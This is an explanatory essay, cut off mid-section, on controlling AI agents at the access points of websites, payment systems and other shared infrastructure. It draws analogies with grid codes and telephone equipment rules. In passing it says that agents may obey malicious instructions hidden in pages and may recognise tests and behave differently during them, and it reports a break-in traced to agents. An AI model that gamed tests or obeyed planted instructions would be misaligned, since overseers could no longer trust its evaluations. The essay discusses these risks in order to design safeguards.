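# Controlling AI Agents at the Access Points of Shared Infrastructure

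## What it means to control agents at the access point

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that pursues a goal by taking actions in outside systems, such as opening web pages, filling in forms, making payments and installing code. Most of these systems are shared infrastructure, meaning websites, networks, payment systems and code repositories that many independent parties use and that one party can damage for the rest. The owner of such a system can check, slow down or refuse a user's equipment or software at the access points where it meets the system. Controlling agents at the access point means setting conditions there instead of relying on an agent's developer to make it behave.

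### One booking, four access points

Suppose a user asks an agent for a morning flight from Lisbon to Berlin, for no more than €200. The agent's operator, the company that runs it as a service, rents a web browser in a data centre from a cloud browser company. This is the first access point. The cloud browser company knows which customer account opened the session, and it could record every page the agent loads. It can close the account, cap the number of sessions or block certain sites. It probably doesn't know the user's name, because its customer is the operator.

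The browser's request for the airline's page first reaches a content delivery network, a company such as Cloudflare whose servers sit between a website and its visitors, deliver copies of pages and filter attacks. The network can see an internet address in a data centre, the browser's description of itself, the pace of the requests and perhaps a signature, but it can't see the user. Cloudflare's *Agents aren’t humans (but they kinda are)* (2026) describes how agents act for millions of people while servers see only intermediaries. The network can deliver the page, delay it, require the visitor to solve a puzzle, or refuse the request. Browserbase, a cloud browser company, complains that websites can't tell a trusted agent from a malicious bot, so agents doing useful work run into defences meant for abuse.

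The airline then sees the passenger's name, the chosen fare and, if the agent logs in, the customer's account. It can require a login, decline the sale or cancel the ticket afterwards, but it can't see the €200 limit. If the agent misreads the page and buys a ticket for €340, the sale looks normal to the airline.

The card network comes last. It carries the payment request from the airline's bank to the bank that issued the user's card. The network and the issuing bank see a card number, a merchant and an amount, and either can stop the payment. Nothing in an ordinary card payment shows them that software made the purchase.

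Four companies could each have stopped the booking, but only the operator knew both who wanted it and what that person had asked for. The four companies have to trust what the operator tells them.

### What an owner can demand

The owner of an access point has roughly four powers. It can require identification, meaning proof of which operator, agent or user is behind an action. It can require attestation, a signed statement that a third party can check about the agent's properties, such as which tools it can use or whether a person approves its purchases. It can limit what the agent does, most simply with a rate limit, which caps how much a party may do in a given time. And it can disconnect the agent.

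Website owners already turn away a lot of software. In the third quarter of 2026, 37.26% of web crawlers' requests ended in an error or a refusal, up from 14.39% a year earlier, according to TechnologyChecker's *What Percentage of Internet Traffic Is Bots?* (2026), which draws on Cloudflare's data. The figure includes requests for pages that don't exist, so not all of these requests were refused. But TechnologyChecker found a bot-filtering product on only about 19% of the 29.9 million business websites it examined, and most of those products were puzzles of the kind used on contact forms.

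Authentication establishes who is making a request, and authorisation determines what they may do, but discussions of agent access tend to conflate the two. An agent that logs in to the airline with the user's password has been authenticated, but that does not settle whether it may spend €340. The distinction also matters for security. Thales (2026), a French technology group that sells bot protection, reports that automated attacks on the interfaces between programs often arrive with valid authentication and well-formed requests. Such an attacker passes the identity check and then misuses the permissions that come with that identity.

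The oldest way to handle authorisation is an access control list, where the owner records who may use which resource. A list works badly when an agent arrives to do a single task on someone else's behalf. *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026) describes an alternative, a digital token that the agent carries. The token contains the agent's identity, the authority it has received, the limits on that authority and an expiry date, and the service can ask the agent to prove that it is the party the token names. Such a token could carry the €200 limit to the airline, but someone must first turn the user's sentence into a rule. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), a legal paper, describes how South and colleagues extend OAuth and OpenID Connect, the standards behind "log in with Google" buttons, to turn plain-language permissions into access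 rules that an auditor can inspect.

### Signatures and hashes

Both checks usually rely on public-key signatures. A program generates a pair of keys, which are in effect very large numbers. It keeps the private key secret and gives the public key to anyone who asks. Combining the private key with a message produces a signature, a short string of digits. Anyone with the public key can then test the signature against the message. The test passes only if the holder of the private key signed that exact message, so it fails if someone changes "1 seat" to "9 seats" after signing. There is no practical way to work out the private key from the public one. A signed request is a web request that carries such a signature, so the recipient can tell who sent it.

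A hash is a fingerprint for data. The common hash function SHA-256 turns any input, whether a password or a film, into 256 binary digits. The same input always produces the same hash, and changing one letter produces a completely different one. There are 2^256 possible hashes, about 10^77, so in practice nobody can find a second input with the same hash. An owner who knows the hash of an approved program can check that a copy is the approved version without comparing the two line by line.

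*Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) proposes a design for agents that work across several organisations. Each agent's identifier is the SHA-256 hash of its public key, so the agent can't choose an identifier it likes. The agent signs each request with its private key, and the system refuses any request without a key before an agent on the receiving side starts to run. In the simulation, an attacker with no credentials failed only 20% of the time when the only obstacle was that the receiving model might refuse, but failed every time once the system required identity.

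That result is nearly true by construction, since an attacker with no key can't sign. The harder cases are an attacker who steals a key and one who makes a new one. Keys are free, and a party whose key is banned can generate another in a fraction of a second. Creating many identities to escape a limit or a ban is called a Sybil attack, and cryptography can't prevent it unless somebody ties each key to something hard to multiply, such as a registered company or a passport. A signature also doesn't prove that an agent means well. Browserbase wrote that signing would let it "assert the good intentions" of its customers' agents, but the airline can verify only that Browserbase sent the request.

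### Why training the agent is not enough

AI companies put a lot of work into making agents follow instructions and refuse harmful ones. Even if they succeed, an airline dealing with one of these agents didn't see the training and may never have heard of the operator. An agent that obeys its user will also obey a fraudster, unless it has learned to recognise and refuse fraud. The published summary of *Infrastructure for AI Agents* argues that alignment techniques (methods for making an AI system act as its developers or users intend) don't assure the other party that a human will be held liable when a user tells an agent to break the law.

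*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) is the standard statement of the case for controls outside the agent. It compares agents to drivers. Countries train drivers, but they also use traffic lights, roundabouts and speed cameras, which work even on badly trained drivers. The paper likewise treats training agents and building outside controls as complementary. It defines agent infrastructure as technical systems and shared protocols outside the agent that mediate and influence its interactions with its surroundings, and it identifies three functions for this infrastructure.

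Attribution connects an action to somebody. Identity binding legally links an agent to a person or company, as a number plate links a car to its keeper. Certification makes it possible to check claims about an agent and to revoke them. An agent ID holds such information for one instance of an agent, since two copies of the same model can serve different users and need different treatment. In the flight example, attribution would let the airline learn which company is responsible for the booking.

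The function that Chan and colleagues call interaction shapes what happens while an agent is working. The idea closest to access control is the agent channel, a separate entrance for agents. If a malicious program were spreading from agent to agent, an airline could close its agent channel and keep selling tickets to people. To encourage agents to use the channel, the airline could let them search faster there than on its ordinary site. Interaction also covers oversight layers that let a person step in and reject an action, protocols for agents to communicate, and devices that hold agents to their commitments.

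Response deals with harm once it has begun, through incident reports and rollbacks. A rollback undoes what the agent did, for example by cancelling the €340 ticket.

These tools face different obstacles. A company can benefit from a rollback or an oversight layer even if it is the first to install one, but an agent ID is useful only if other parties recognise it, which requires many owners and operators to act together. Certifiers, meanwhile, may be unreliable. Chan and colleagues give the example of TRUSTe, a firm that certified websites' privacy policies, often without making any checks. Research they cite found that sites with its seal were significantly less trustworthy than sites without it.

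In May 2026 Singapore held its second International Scientific Exchange on AI Safety, which led to a consensus statement on research priorities with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. The contributors added societal resilience to the earlier three pillars of risk assessment, development and control, because growing numbers of incidents had shown that prevention alone was not enough. They placed infrastructure for agents under this new pillar and used Chan and colleagues' three functions to organize the discussion. They judged that the field agrees most on attribution and that the tools for detecting and repairing harm are less mature. They also warned that the companies providing agents may not agree on common standards or follow them. The statement does not commit any government or company to build anything.

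*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, reaches a similar conclusion from the point of view of a business that uses agents. It distinguishes agents that stay inside one organisation, agents that interact under rules several organisations have agreed, and agents that operate on the open internet. At each step, the business can control less by itself, and more depends on shared rules and public infrastructure.

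### How much of the traffic is automated

In June 2026 Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, announced that bots had overtaken people on the web, by 57.4% to 42.6%, though SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that he also called the data "a bit messy". The figure is widely misread. Affiverse's *Cloudflare Bot Data Raises New Questions for Affiliate Attribution* (2026) explains that it covers only requests for HTML, the web pages themselves. It also includes every kind of bot, including search engine crawlers. Across all web requests, including images and scripts, people were still the majority in the third quarter of 2026, with bots at 35.49%, up from 30.13% a year earlier, according to TechnologyChecker's reading of Cloudflare's data.

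Both figures can be right. Suppose a person and a crawler open the same page, and the person's browser also fetches 30 images and scripts that the crawler ignores. The crawler then makes half of the page requests but one in 32 of all requests.

Measures of automated traffic are estimates. Cloudflare scores each request from 1 to 99, and its *Glossary* defines scores of 1 to 29 as likely automated and higher scores as likely human. Thales estimates that bots made up more than 53% of web traffic in 2025, but TechnologyChecker notes that such figures come from the applications Thales defends, where bots concentrate.

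None of this counts AI agents in particular, for which the evidence is thinner. *The Great Divergence* (Weiss, 2026) put agents at 0.16% of verified bot traffic in the first quarter of 2026. "Verified" bots are those that declare themselves and that Cloudflare has vetted, so the figure excludes agents that pass for people. It is also out of date. By September, the program that fetches pages for users of Anthropic's Claude alone made 5.72% of verified bot requests, although TechnologyChecker suspects that new labelling explains much of its sudden appearance in June. Growth rates are high but hard to use. *Turns out Dead Internet Theory was right* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that the security firm HUMAN Security measured a 7,851% rise in a year in traffic from agents that click and fill in forms. That is about an eightyfold increase, probably from a tiny base. A competitor, DataDome, saw agent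 traffic grow by 41.5% in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Half the AI bot traffic hammering your website comes from Meta* (Pogorelec, 2026). Request counts also don't show how many people use agents, because one instruction from one person can set off a huge number of requests, as TechSpot's *Bots have officially overtaken humans on the internet* points out.

Agents appear to be a small part of automated traffic, but the fastest-growing part. Cloudflare, Thales, HUMAN Security and DataDome all sell protection against bots, so they have little reason to understate the numbers.

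### The case against

Osmonbekov reports that agents that browse the way people do routinely get past filters. The same filters also partly blocked between 7% and 15% of genuine traffic in a study at the University of Bamberg. An agent blocked at one access point can also try another, so the value of a check depends on the checks at the alternatives. Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) would like to limit agents' access to payment systems, but they concede that strict limits could push agents towards cryptocurrencies, which have no identity layer and no way to reverse a payment.

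Tying agents to people also threatens privacy, because somebody has to collect records of who did what, and those records can leak. Chan and colleagues warn that less anonymity can expose people to harassment and discourage whistleblowers. An owner who wants to keep agents out may also ask everyone to prove that they are human. Hadfield and colleagues answer that identification requirements should rise with the stakes, just as a person needs identification to open a bank account but not to pay in cash. They also favour registered pseudonyms, which a registry can trace to a person when there is cause. They want that tracing because, although the 2026 break-in at the AI company Hugging Face was traced to OpenAI's agents, the next one might not be traceable to anyone.

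Technical work does least to answer the objection about power, which is that whoever checks agents decides which agents can do business. *Content Independence Day, one year on*, by Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear, reports that more than 20% of the web sits behind Cloudflare's network. By default, the company blocks crawlers that collect AI training data on every new site. It also gives site owners tools to charge for access, which Cloudflare's *The Internet has a second audience* (2026) announced. To join Cloudflare's list of trusted bots and agents, an operator has to apply, satisfy the company's policy and generate enough traffic, and an operator whose traffic goes quiet drops off the list. Agent Community's *Web Bot Auth, not for agents* calls this both quality control for paying customers and gatekeeping for the wider web. That seems right, because a traffic threshold that keeps out throwaway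 identities also keeps out a two-person start-up with too little traffic.

Access points on a power line, at a stock exchange and in front of an airline's website have little in common technically, but the same questions apply to all of them: what the owner checks, who does the checking (the owner, the agent's operator or a third party), what happens to those who fail, and what gets through anyway. For the flight to Berlin, the content delivery network checks a signature if there is one and guesses from behaviour if there isn't. A visitor that fails is given a puzzle or refused. An agent that browses enough like a person can still book a seat.

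## Electricity grid codes: technical conditions for connecting

A grid code sets the technical conditions that a power station, a set of solar panels or a large data centre must meet to connect to the electricity grid. It specifies which voltages and frequencies the equipment must tolerate, how it must respond when they drift, and when it must disconnect.

Mains electricity alternates at 50 cycles a second, or 50 hertz (Hz), in Europe and at 60 Hz in North America. The frequency holds steady only while power stations produce as much as customers use. If they produce more, their turbines speed up and the frequency rises, and if they produce less, it falls. At any moment, the frequency is almost the same everywhere on a connected grid, even in cities as far apart as Lisbon and Warsaw. Voltage varies more from place to place, but a short circuit on one big line can pull it down across a region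 for a fraction of a second.

A meter measures these two quantities whoever owns the equipment behind it. The utility knows its customer's name for billing, but the code applies to the equipment. That makes grid codes an attractive model for AI agents. If an airline could work the same way, it could check only an agent's behavior and ignore its identity and goals. Electricity companies have decades of experience with this approach, including some expensive mistakes.

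### Who writes the code and how equipment passes

Usually the company that runs the grid drafts the code and a public regulator approves it. In the European Union, the main code for generators is Regulation 2016/631. The association of transmission operators drafted it, the European Commission made it law in 2016, and national operators set exact values within the ranges it allows. The regulation sorts generators into four classes, and the duties increase with size. The thresholds below are the highest it permits in continental Europe. Countries can choose lower ones. Germany, for example, starts type B at 135 kW.

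| Class | Size | Main duties added | How the owner shows compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | from 0.8 kW | Tolerate a range of frequencies, cut output when frequency is too high, stop on a signal | A form that lists equipment certificates |
| B | from 1 MW | Stay connected through brief voltage drops, reduce output on instruction | A file with test results and a statement of compliance |
| C | from 50 MW | Raise or lower output to correct the frequency, supply a computer model of the plant | The same file, with more tests and simulations |
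| D | from 75 MW, or any plant connected at 110 kV or more | Tolerate and help control a wide range of voltages | Separate permissions to energise, to run provisionally and to run permanently |

The operator must refuse to connect a generator that doesn't comply and has no exemption, and it must apply the rules without discrimination. The owner must keep the plant compliant throughout its life and tell the operator before modifying anything that could affect compliance. The operator can ask the owner to repeat the tests.

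The United States relies more on private standards. IEEE 1547, from an engineers' association, covers small generators on local networks. Utilities, manufacturers and laboratories write it, and it is not binding until a state regulator or a utility adopts it. UL 1741, from a product-testing company, sets out how to test inverters, which convert the direct current from solar panels into the grid's alternating current.

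The central check is a type test, in which a laboratory connects a sample inverter to a programmable power supply that imitates the grid. Engineers lower the voltage or raise the frequency step by step and time the inverter's response. If the sample passes, every unit of that model is approved. The factory runs a shorter check on each unit, and somebody confirms the settings on site after installation. Telephone companies came to rely on a similar approval for equipment that customers plug in.

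Type testing means a utility doesn't have to examine every inverter, but it works only if the installed units match the tested sample. Idaho National Laboratory's *Digital Assurance for Grid Reliability in the Era of Large Load Growth* (2026) reports that the checks before start-up at larger plants don't always ensure that the plant's settings match those in the computer model the utility approved.

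Splitting the work among several bodies also limits the power of each. A European grid operator can refuse to connect a solar farm, but only for reasons set in advance. Cloudflare, by contrast, both writes the policy for its list of trusted agents and decides who meets it.

### Germany's 50.2 Hz problem

Until 2011, German rules required small solar inverters to switch off within a fifth of a second if the grid frequency rose above 50.2 Hz. A frequency that high suggested that part of the local network had been disconnected from the rest of the grid while solar panels kept it live, which could kill a repair worker who thought the line was dead. The rule made sense when solar panels were rare, because the grid could lose a few of them without harm.

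After Germany subsidised solar power, its grid had many inverters set to switch off at 50.2 Hz, and by 2011 roughly 9 GW of output could depend on them on a sunny day. Grid operators across continental Europe together kept about 3 GW of fast reserve, enough to cover the sudden loss of two very large reactors. If the frequency reached 50.2 Hz at midday, the inverters would all switch off at once. A small surplus of power would become a shortage about three times the size of the reserve, and the frequency would drop. At 49 Hz, automatic equipment starts cutting off customers to save the rest of the grid.

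A frequency of 50.2 Hz was unusual but quite possible. At about ten in the evening on 4 November 2006, a badly coordinated line shutdown in northern Germany split the European grid into three parts, and the frequency in the north-eastern part briefly went above 51 Hz. Solar panels produce nothing at that hour.

None of these inverters was defective. They passed the type test, which checked that an inverter switched off at 50.2 Hz. Nobody had checked what would happen when hundreds of thousands of them did so together, and better compliance would have made the problem worse because more of them would have switched off at once.

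The replacement rule, in force for new small systems from January 2012, swapped the threshold for a slope. Above 50.2 Hz an inverter cuts its output by 40% for every further hertz, measured from what it was producing when the frequency crossed the line. At 50.7 Hz, half a hertz above, it has cut 20%, so a roof producing 5 kW goes down to 4 kW. Only above 51.5 Hz does it disconnect. For 9 GW of solar power the difference looks like this:

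| Frequency | Output under the old rule | Output under the new rule |
|---|---|---|
| 50.1 Hz | 9 GW | 9 GW |
| 50.3 Hz | 0 | 8.64 GW |
| 50.7 Hz | 0 | 7.2 GW |
| 51.5 Hz | 0 | 4.32 GW |

With the slope, the same panels counteract a rise in frequency. They reduce the surplus more as the frequency climbs, and less as it returns to normal.

The inverters already on people's roofs still had the old setting. An ordinance of July 2012 required a retrofit of about 315,000 systems larger than 10 kW, with the last deadline at the end of 2014. Cost estimates ranged from €65 million to €175 million. Electricity customers paid through their bills, because the owners had only done what the rules required. Technicians set some inverters that couldn't follow the slope to switch off at different frequencies, so that they would drop out a few at a time.

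The 2016 European code required even the smallest class of generators to reduce their output gradually as grid frequency rises above a set threshold. Each grid operator chooses the threshold, between 50.2 and 50.5 Hz, and the steepness of the reduction, from about 17% to 100% of output per hertz.

### From mandatory tripping to mandatory ride-through

American standards had a similar flaw, mainly in their voltage rules. The 2003 version of IEEE 1547 required a small generator to disconnect, or trip, within two seconds if the voltage fell to 60% of normal. This rule was also meant to protect local safety.

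On 16 August 2016 the Blue Cut wildfire burned under a corridor of power lines east of Los Angeles and caused more than a dozen short circuits. The grid's protection cleared each one in a fraction of a second, as it should. During the worst one, solar plants stopped delivering almost 1,200 MW, although none had lost its connection. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes reliability standards for the grid in the United States and Canada, attributed about 700 MW of the loss to inverters that had misread the frequency. The short circuit distorted the voltage wave for an instant, which caused the inverters to calculate a frequency below 57 Hz and trip at once. The true frequency never fell below about 59.8 Hz. Most of the remaining inverters paused because the voltage was outside their range.

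These were large plants on the transmission grid, so IEEE 1547 didn't apply to them. NERC's standard for such plants included a chart with a zone in which a generator must not trip. NERC found that manufacturers had assumed a generator must trip anywhere outside that zone, when the standard only permitted it to.

The 2018 version of IEEE 1547 then reversed the rules, requiring inverters to stay connected through brief disturbances, which is known as ride-through. An inverter in the most demanding category must keep running for at least ten seconds at 60% of normal voltage. Requirements for larger plants took longer. PJM Interconnection, which runs the grid for 13 states and Washington, DC, approved voluntary guidelines in 2019. In 2022 a routine fault near Odessa, Texas, tripped about 1.7 GW of solar output, which Idaho National Laboratory attributes to default protection settings that may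 suit small local installations. Federal regulators approved mandatory ride-through for larger plants on 24 July 2025, nearly nine years after the fire and after NERC had published ten major event reports.

Part of the delay came from a change in what was connecting. *Grid codes for renewable powered systems* (Anisie, Nair and colleagues, 2022), a report for the International Renewable Energy Agency, explains that codes developed around a modest number of large power stations with heavy spinning turbines, while solar and wind plants connect through electronic inverters, which changes how the whole grid reacts to a disturbance. The manufacturer's programming determines how an inverter reacts.

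### Data centres that leave all at once

By the time the solar rules were in place, the same problem had appeared among electricity customers. Data centres have batteries that take over when the mains supply dips, and diesel generators as further backup. This equipment protects the computers, but nobody considered the grid when designing it.

On 10 July 2024, a 230 kV line in Northern Virginia developed a fault. Grid equipment automatically reconnects a line after a fault, because most faults clear by themselves. This one didn't, so the voltage dipped again at each attempt. Many of the data centres followed what Idaho National Laboratory calls a "three-strikes" policy, under which a site switches to its own generators after three disturbances within a set time and stays on them. Together, about 60 data centres took around 1,500 MW of demand off the grid. The utilities knew little about the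 data centres' battery settings beforehand.

A larger incident of this kind occurred on 22 July 2026. According to PJM, a mechanical failure took a 230 kV line out of service at 7:56 in the morning, and data centres drawing 2,970 MW switched to backup power. The drop in demand raised the voltage in the area, which caused another 1,099 MW of demand to disconnect. PJM puts the total at about 3,800 MW, slightly less than the sum of these two figures. *Massive disconnect of power roiled largest US electric grid* (McLaughlin, 2026) reports that sensors picked up the voltage disturbance from Washington to Chicago.

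The grid coped with the event. The frequency peaked at 60.092 Hz, and PJM restored the balance within nine minutes, when the standard allows thirty (PJM 2026). But the event was two and a half times the size of the one in 2024. The grid's own protection had again worked, and the chair of PJM's operating committee said of the data centres that "we feel they are disconnecting too early". Savalia (2026), in *3 GW Off PJM, Again*, expected mandatory ride-through rules soon because of the 2024 precedent.

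NERC had already issued an alert on 4 May 2026 at Level 3, its highest level, which it had used only twice before in its 58-year history, according to Climate Solutions Law's *Proposed “Computational Load Entity” Criteria Posted for Comments* (2026). The alert went to grid companies because data centres weren't subject to NERC's standards. It listed seven actions, including collecting technical data from data centres, testing sites before they start up, installing fault recorders and setting up lines of communication for emergencies. The companies had to reply by 3 August, but they faced no penalty if they took none of these actions, according to NERC's *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (2026).

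Regions are adopting binding rules one at a time. Texas was first, and *Texas PUC approves ‘ride-through’ rules for data centers* (DiGangi, 2026) reported the state regulator's approval in July. *PJM LCL Ride-through Requirements* (Egan and Choi, 2026) compares the Texas rule with PJM's proposal. In Texas, if the voltage falls to 70% of normal, a data centre drawing 100 MW may reduce its draw to 70 MW. Once the voltage is back above 90%, the data centre has two seconds to return to more than 90 MW. PJM also proposes two seconds, and a draft from the operator of the central US grid allows one. Dominion, the utility in Northern Virginia, asks data centres to withstand at least six automatic reconnection attempts, which would rule out a three-strikes setting.

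Texas exempted sites that were already running by 14 November 2025, and many that had signed contracts by then. This spares their owners a retrofit like Germany's but leaves in place the equipment that caused the problem. The requirement to stay connected at voltages between 50% and 80% also doesn't take full effect until 2028. A draft NERC paper still recommends the Texas rule as the starting point for a national rule, according to Texas RE's *Large Load Risk*.

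Six days before the July event, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission had ordered NERC to deliver a first set of enforceable standards by the end of 2026. NERC planned for its board to adopt the set in December, according to its *Large Loads Action Plan Q2 2026 Update* (2026). *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption* (Walton, 2026) reported in October that the proposed rules would cover sites of 50 MW or more connected at 100 kV or above. NERC and PJM each sent proposals to the commission in November, according to *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements* (Patel, 2026). NERC's first set contains no minimum ride-through requirement. PJM expects such a requirement in 2027, three years after the first 1,500 MW loss.

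### What a website could measure in the same way

The operator of an access point can measure some of an agent's conduct without knowing anything about the agent. A website, for example, can count an agent's requests per minute, open sessions, failed logins and seats reserved without payment. It can also measure how the agent responds when the site is under strain, which is the closest match to a grid code. An overloaded server can answer with a standard code meaning "too many requests" and state how long to wait. A code of conduct for agents could go further and require them to reduce their request rate as the site slows, so that an agent making 60 requests a minute drops to 30 when the site's response time doubles and to 15 when it doubles again. The site could check compliance by deliberately slowing a few responses.

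Technical conditions for connecting cover harm that comes from quantity, as nearly all harm on a grid does. A megawatt strains the lines equally whether a fraudster or a hospital draws it, so the grid's owner loses little by not knowing which it is. The harm an AI agent does, however, often depends on what its request means. An airline cannot measure intent, permission or honesty. The airline that sold the €340 ticket to Berlin, for example, had no way to see the user's €200 limit.

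The European code does not apply to generators below 0.8 kW because one that small can't do much damage. But a single well-formed request from an agent can empty a bank account or delete a company's code. Rules for agents could still impose more duties on higher classes, but the classes would have to be based on what an agent has permission to do, such as how much it can spend or what it can delete, rather than on how much traffic it sends.

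Measuring at the connection has turned out to be insufficient even for electricity. A meter shows how much power a data centre draws now, but not how the site will respond to the next voltage dip, which depends on battery settings behind the meter. NERC therefore wants grid companies to collect those settings and to find out whether a site trains AI models or mines cryptocurrency, with a new review if it switches from one to the other. Website owners have the same problem. An agent can behave well for months and still obey a malicious instruction hidden in a page, and the owner can't detect this weakness from its earlier traffic. To learn about it in advance, the owner has to test the agent or get reliable information about how its operator configured it, and proving an agent's configuration to an outsider is itself a technical problem.

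A type test would help less with agents than with inverters. A laboratory can test an inverter across most of its range because it responds to only a few quantities, but nobody can test an agent on every page it might read. The agent's operator can also change the model or the instructions at any time, and the certificate then no longer describes the agent in use. An agent might also recognise the test. Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that detected emissions tests and reduced emissions only while they ran, and an agent has far more information than a car from which to recognise a test. Tests seem most promising for narrow functions that ordinary software around the model enforces, such as keeping to a request rate, stopping on a signal or refusing to pay above a limit.

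Baglino, Troy and colleagues, executives at Nvidia and three energy companies, argue that a duty to do no harm to the grid should be "built into the AI data center rather than promised by its operator". They want regulators to reward measured performance instead of prescribing equipment. They sell the equipment that would build in this protection, but the distinction between a built-in safeguard and a promised one is still a good one. For AI agents, it favours a spending limit in the payment software over an instruction in the agent's prompt.

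Of the grid problems described here, the 50.2 Hz problem probably applies most closely to AI agents. Large numbers of agents run on a handful of models, often with the same default settings, so they are likely to react to an event in the same way. Suppose 30,000 agents are checking fares when an airline's site fails, and a well-meant rule requires each to try again after exactly 60 seconds. When the site comes back, it receives 30,000 requests in one second. If each agent instead retries at a random moment in the next ten minutes, the site gets about 50 requests a second. Programmers already add random delays like this to ordinary software, for the same reason that German technicians staggered the switch-off frequencies. A rule that requires every agent to abandon its task at the first sign of trouble has the same flaw as the old German rule, and so does a certificate that rewards agents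 for doing so. Something like the second wave in Virginia is also likely, since agents that give up on one airline's site will all turn to its competitors.

Grid operators are also better placed than website owners to stop a company from splitting up its use to stay under a limit. PJM's draft *Minimum Voltage Ride-Through Requirements for Large Computational Loads* (2026) applies to loads that add up to 50 MW or more, so a company shouldn't be able to avoid it by dividing a large site into smaller ones. PJM can enforce this because high-voltage connections are visible and take years to get. A website owner who measures only conduct has no such defence against a Sybil attack, because they can't add up the activity of a thousand accounts that each stay under the limit.

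## Telephone networks: approved equipment and signed calls

US telephone companies have controlled access to their networks in two ways. Since the 1970s they have had to accept any equipment that stays within published electrical limits, much as a grid accepts an inverter whose model has passed a type test, and this requirement broke a monopoly. Since 2021 they have also signed calls, so that the company delivering a call can see which company vouches for the caller's number. The signatures have made calls easier to trace, but many fraudulent calls are signed too.

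### The ban on outside equipment

Until 1968 AT&T and its local Bell companies ran most of the American telephone network and supplied everything attached to it, including customers' telephones. AT&T's tariff, the published terms on which it sold service, banned any device the company hadn't supplied and allowed it to cut off a customer who connected one. The Arizona Court of Appeals (1982) later explained that a telephone company had to provide all the equipment its customers needed, and that nobody else could attach any.

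AT&T defended the ban on engineering grounds. It was responsible for the whole system, so it wanted absolute control over every part. It argued that if outsiders supplied some of the parts, responsibility for making the system work would be divided, and that independent manufacturers would resist any network improvement that made their products obsolete.

The ban covered even harmless objects such as the Hush-A-Phone, a cup that clipped onto the mouthpiece so that people nearby couldn't overhear. In 1956 a federal appeals court ruled that subscribers may use their telephones in ways that are "privately beneficial without being publicly detrimental". The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American telephone companies, then ordered AT&T to allow any device that did not harm its staff, its facilities or other people's service. AT&T's revised tariff still prohibited devices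 that linked its network to another system, and the FCC let the tariff take effect.

One such device was the Carterfone, which Thomas Carter began selling in 1959. It let somebody on a two-way radio talk to somebody on the telephone. An operator at the radio's base station placed a telephone handset on the Carterfone's cradle, and the device switched on the radio transmitter whenever the telephone caller spoke. Although no wire connected the device to AT&T's line, AT&T warned customers that they could face the penalties in its tariff for using it. Carter sued under antitrust law, and the court referred the question of the tariff to the FCC.

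The FCC's hearing examiner found that the Carterfone did no harm, but he didn't consider a general ban on such devices unwise because he saw a risk of "serious harm to the heart of the nation's communications network". The commissioners disagreed and struck down the whole ban. Writing for the Commission in *Use of the Carterfone Device in Message Toll Telephone Service*, Johnson (1968) faulted the tariff because it "prohibits the use of harmless as well as harmful devices". The tariff was also discriminatory, because AT&T approved its own equipment for the same purpose. AT&T argued that it hadn't known the Carterfone was harmless, but the Commission called this irrelevant because AT&T had barred the device without regard to its effect.

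After the decision, AT&T could still refuse devices that caused harm and set reasonable standards for the rest. If it improved the network, it could revise the standards, and owners of outdated devices would have to rebuild them or stop using them.

### From AT&T's box to published limits

AT&T used those powers to keep most of its control. From January 1969 customers could connect their own modems, including those sold by AT&T's rivals, but only through a "protective connecting arrangement", according to History of Computer Communications' *AT&T and Computer Inquiry I 1969*. This was a box of protective circuits that customers had to lease from the telephone company. Under the new tariffs, only the telephone company could supply devices that sent dialling signals, which the FCC noted included the ordinary dial telephone. Critics said the tariffs breached the Carterfone decision, but the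 FCC let them take effect, with Johnson dissenting.

In 1975 the FCC adopted Part 68 of its rules, which put the protection inside the customer's own device and made the box unnecessary. Court challenges delayed it, and it took full effect in 1977. Part 68 defines harm to the network as one of four things:

- electrical danger to the telephone company's workers
- damage to its equipment
- malfunction of its billing equipment
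- worse service for anyone other than the device's user and the person at the other end of the call

The last item excludes poor service to a telephone's owner and the people he talks to, so a telephone with terrible sound does no harm in this sense.

The FCC set limits for each kind of harm that a laboratory could test. A modem's signal, averaged over three seconds, could not exceed about an eighth of a milliwatt, because a stronger signal leaks into neighbouring calls. A modem that answered a call had to wait two seconds before sending data, so that the exchange had time to record the start of the call for billing. Each device also carried a number showing how much of the line's ringing current it used. A typical line could ring devices whose numbers added up to no more than five, the equivalent of five standard telephones. The German solar rules had no such limit on the combined effect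 of many approved devices.

To get approval, a manufacturer had a laboratory test a sample. The tests included electrical surges that imitated lightning. The manufacturer sent the results to the FCC, which issued a registration number for the product. Anyone could then buy one and plug it in. If a device harmed the network, the telephone company could disconnect it temporarily, but had to notify the customer, give them a chance to fix the fault and tell them they could complain to the FCC.

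In 2000 the FCC gave up approving equipment itself. Its order, published in the Federal Register as *2000 biennial regulatory review of adopting technical criteria and approving terminal equipment* (2001), gave responsibility for the technical criteria to the Administrative Council for Terminal Attachments, an industry body sponsored by two trade associations. A manufacturer can now ask a private certification body to approve a product or vouch for its own product in a "supplier's declaration of conformity". Some parties asked the FCC to reconsider these declarations, but it refused in 2002.

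According to the regulation's text at FindLaw, a declaration means that a responsible company has determined that the equipment meets the criteria, as long as nobody makes unauthorised changes and the owner maintains it properly. That company is the certificate holder for a certified product and usually the manufacturer for a declared one, according to the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations.

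Letting manufacturers declare their own compliance seems to work for telephones because the limits are few and physical. Anyone who doubts a declaration can buy the product and repeat the test. Outsiders can't check an agent operator's declaration this way, because the operator runs the software on its own servers.

Part 68 shows that a neutral standard of harm can open a network that its owner wants to keep closed. An airline that admitted its own booking agent and barred all others for security reasons would be in much the same position as AT&T in 1968. Under the Carterfone test, it would have to show that the other agents did harm, or publish limits that any agent could meet. But AT&T was a common carrier, legally required to serve the public on reasonable terms and without undue discrimination, and most websites have no such duty. Even though a regulator could strike down its tariff,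 AT&T kept restricting outside equipment for 21 years after the Hush-A-Phone ruling.

The limits also covered only the equipment. An approved telephone works just as well for a swindler as for anybody else.

### How carriers sign a call

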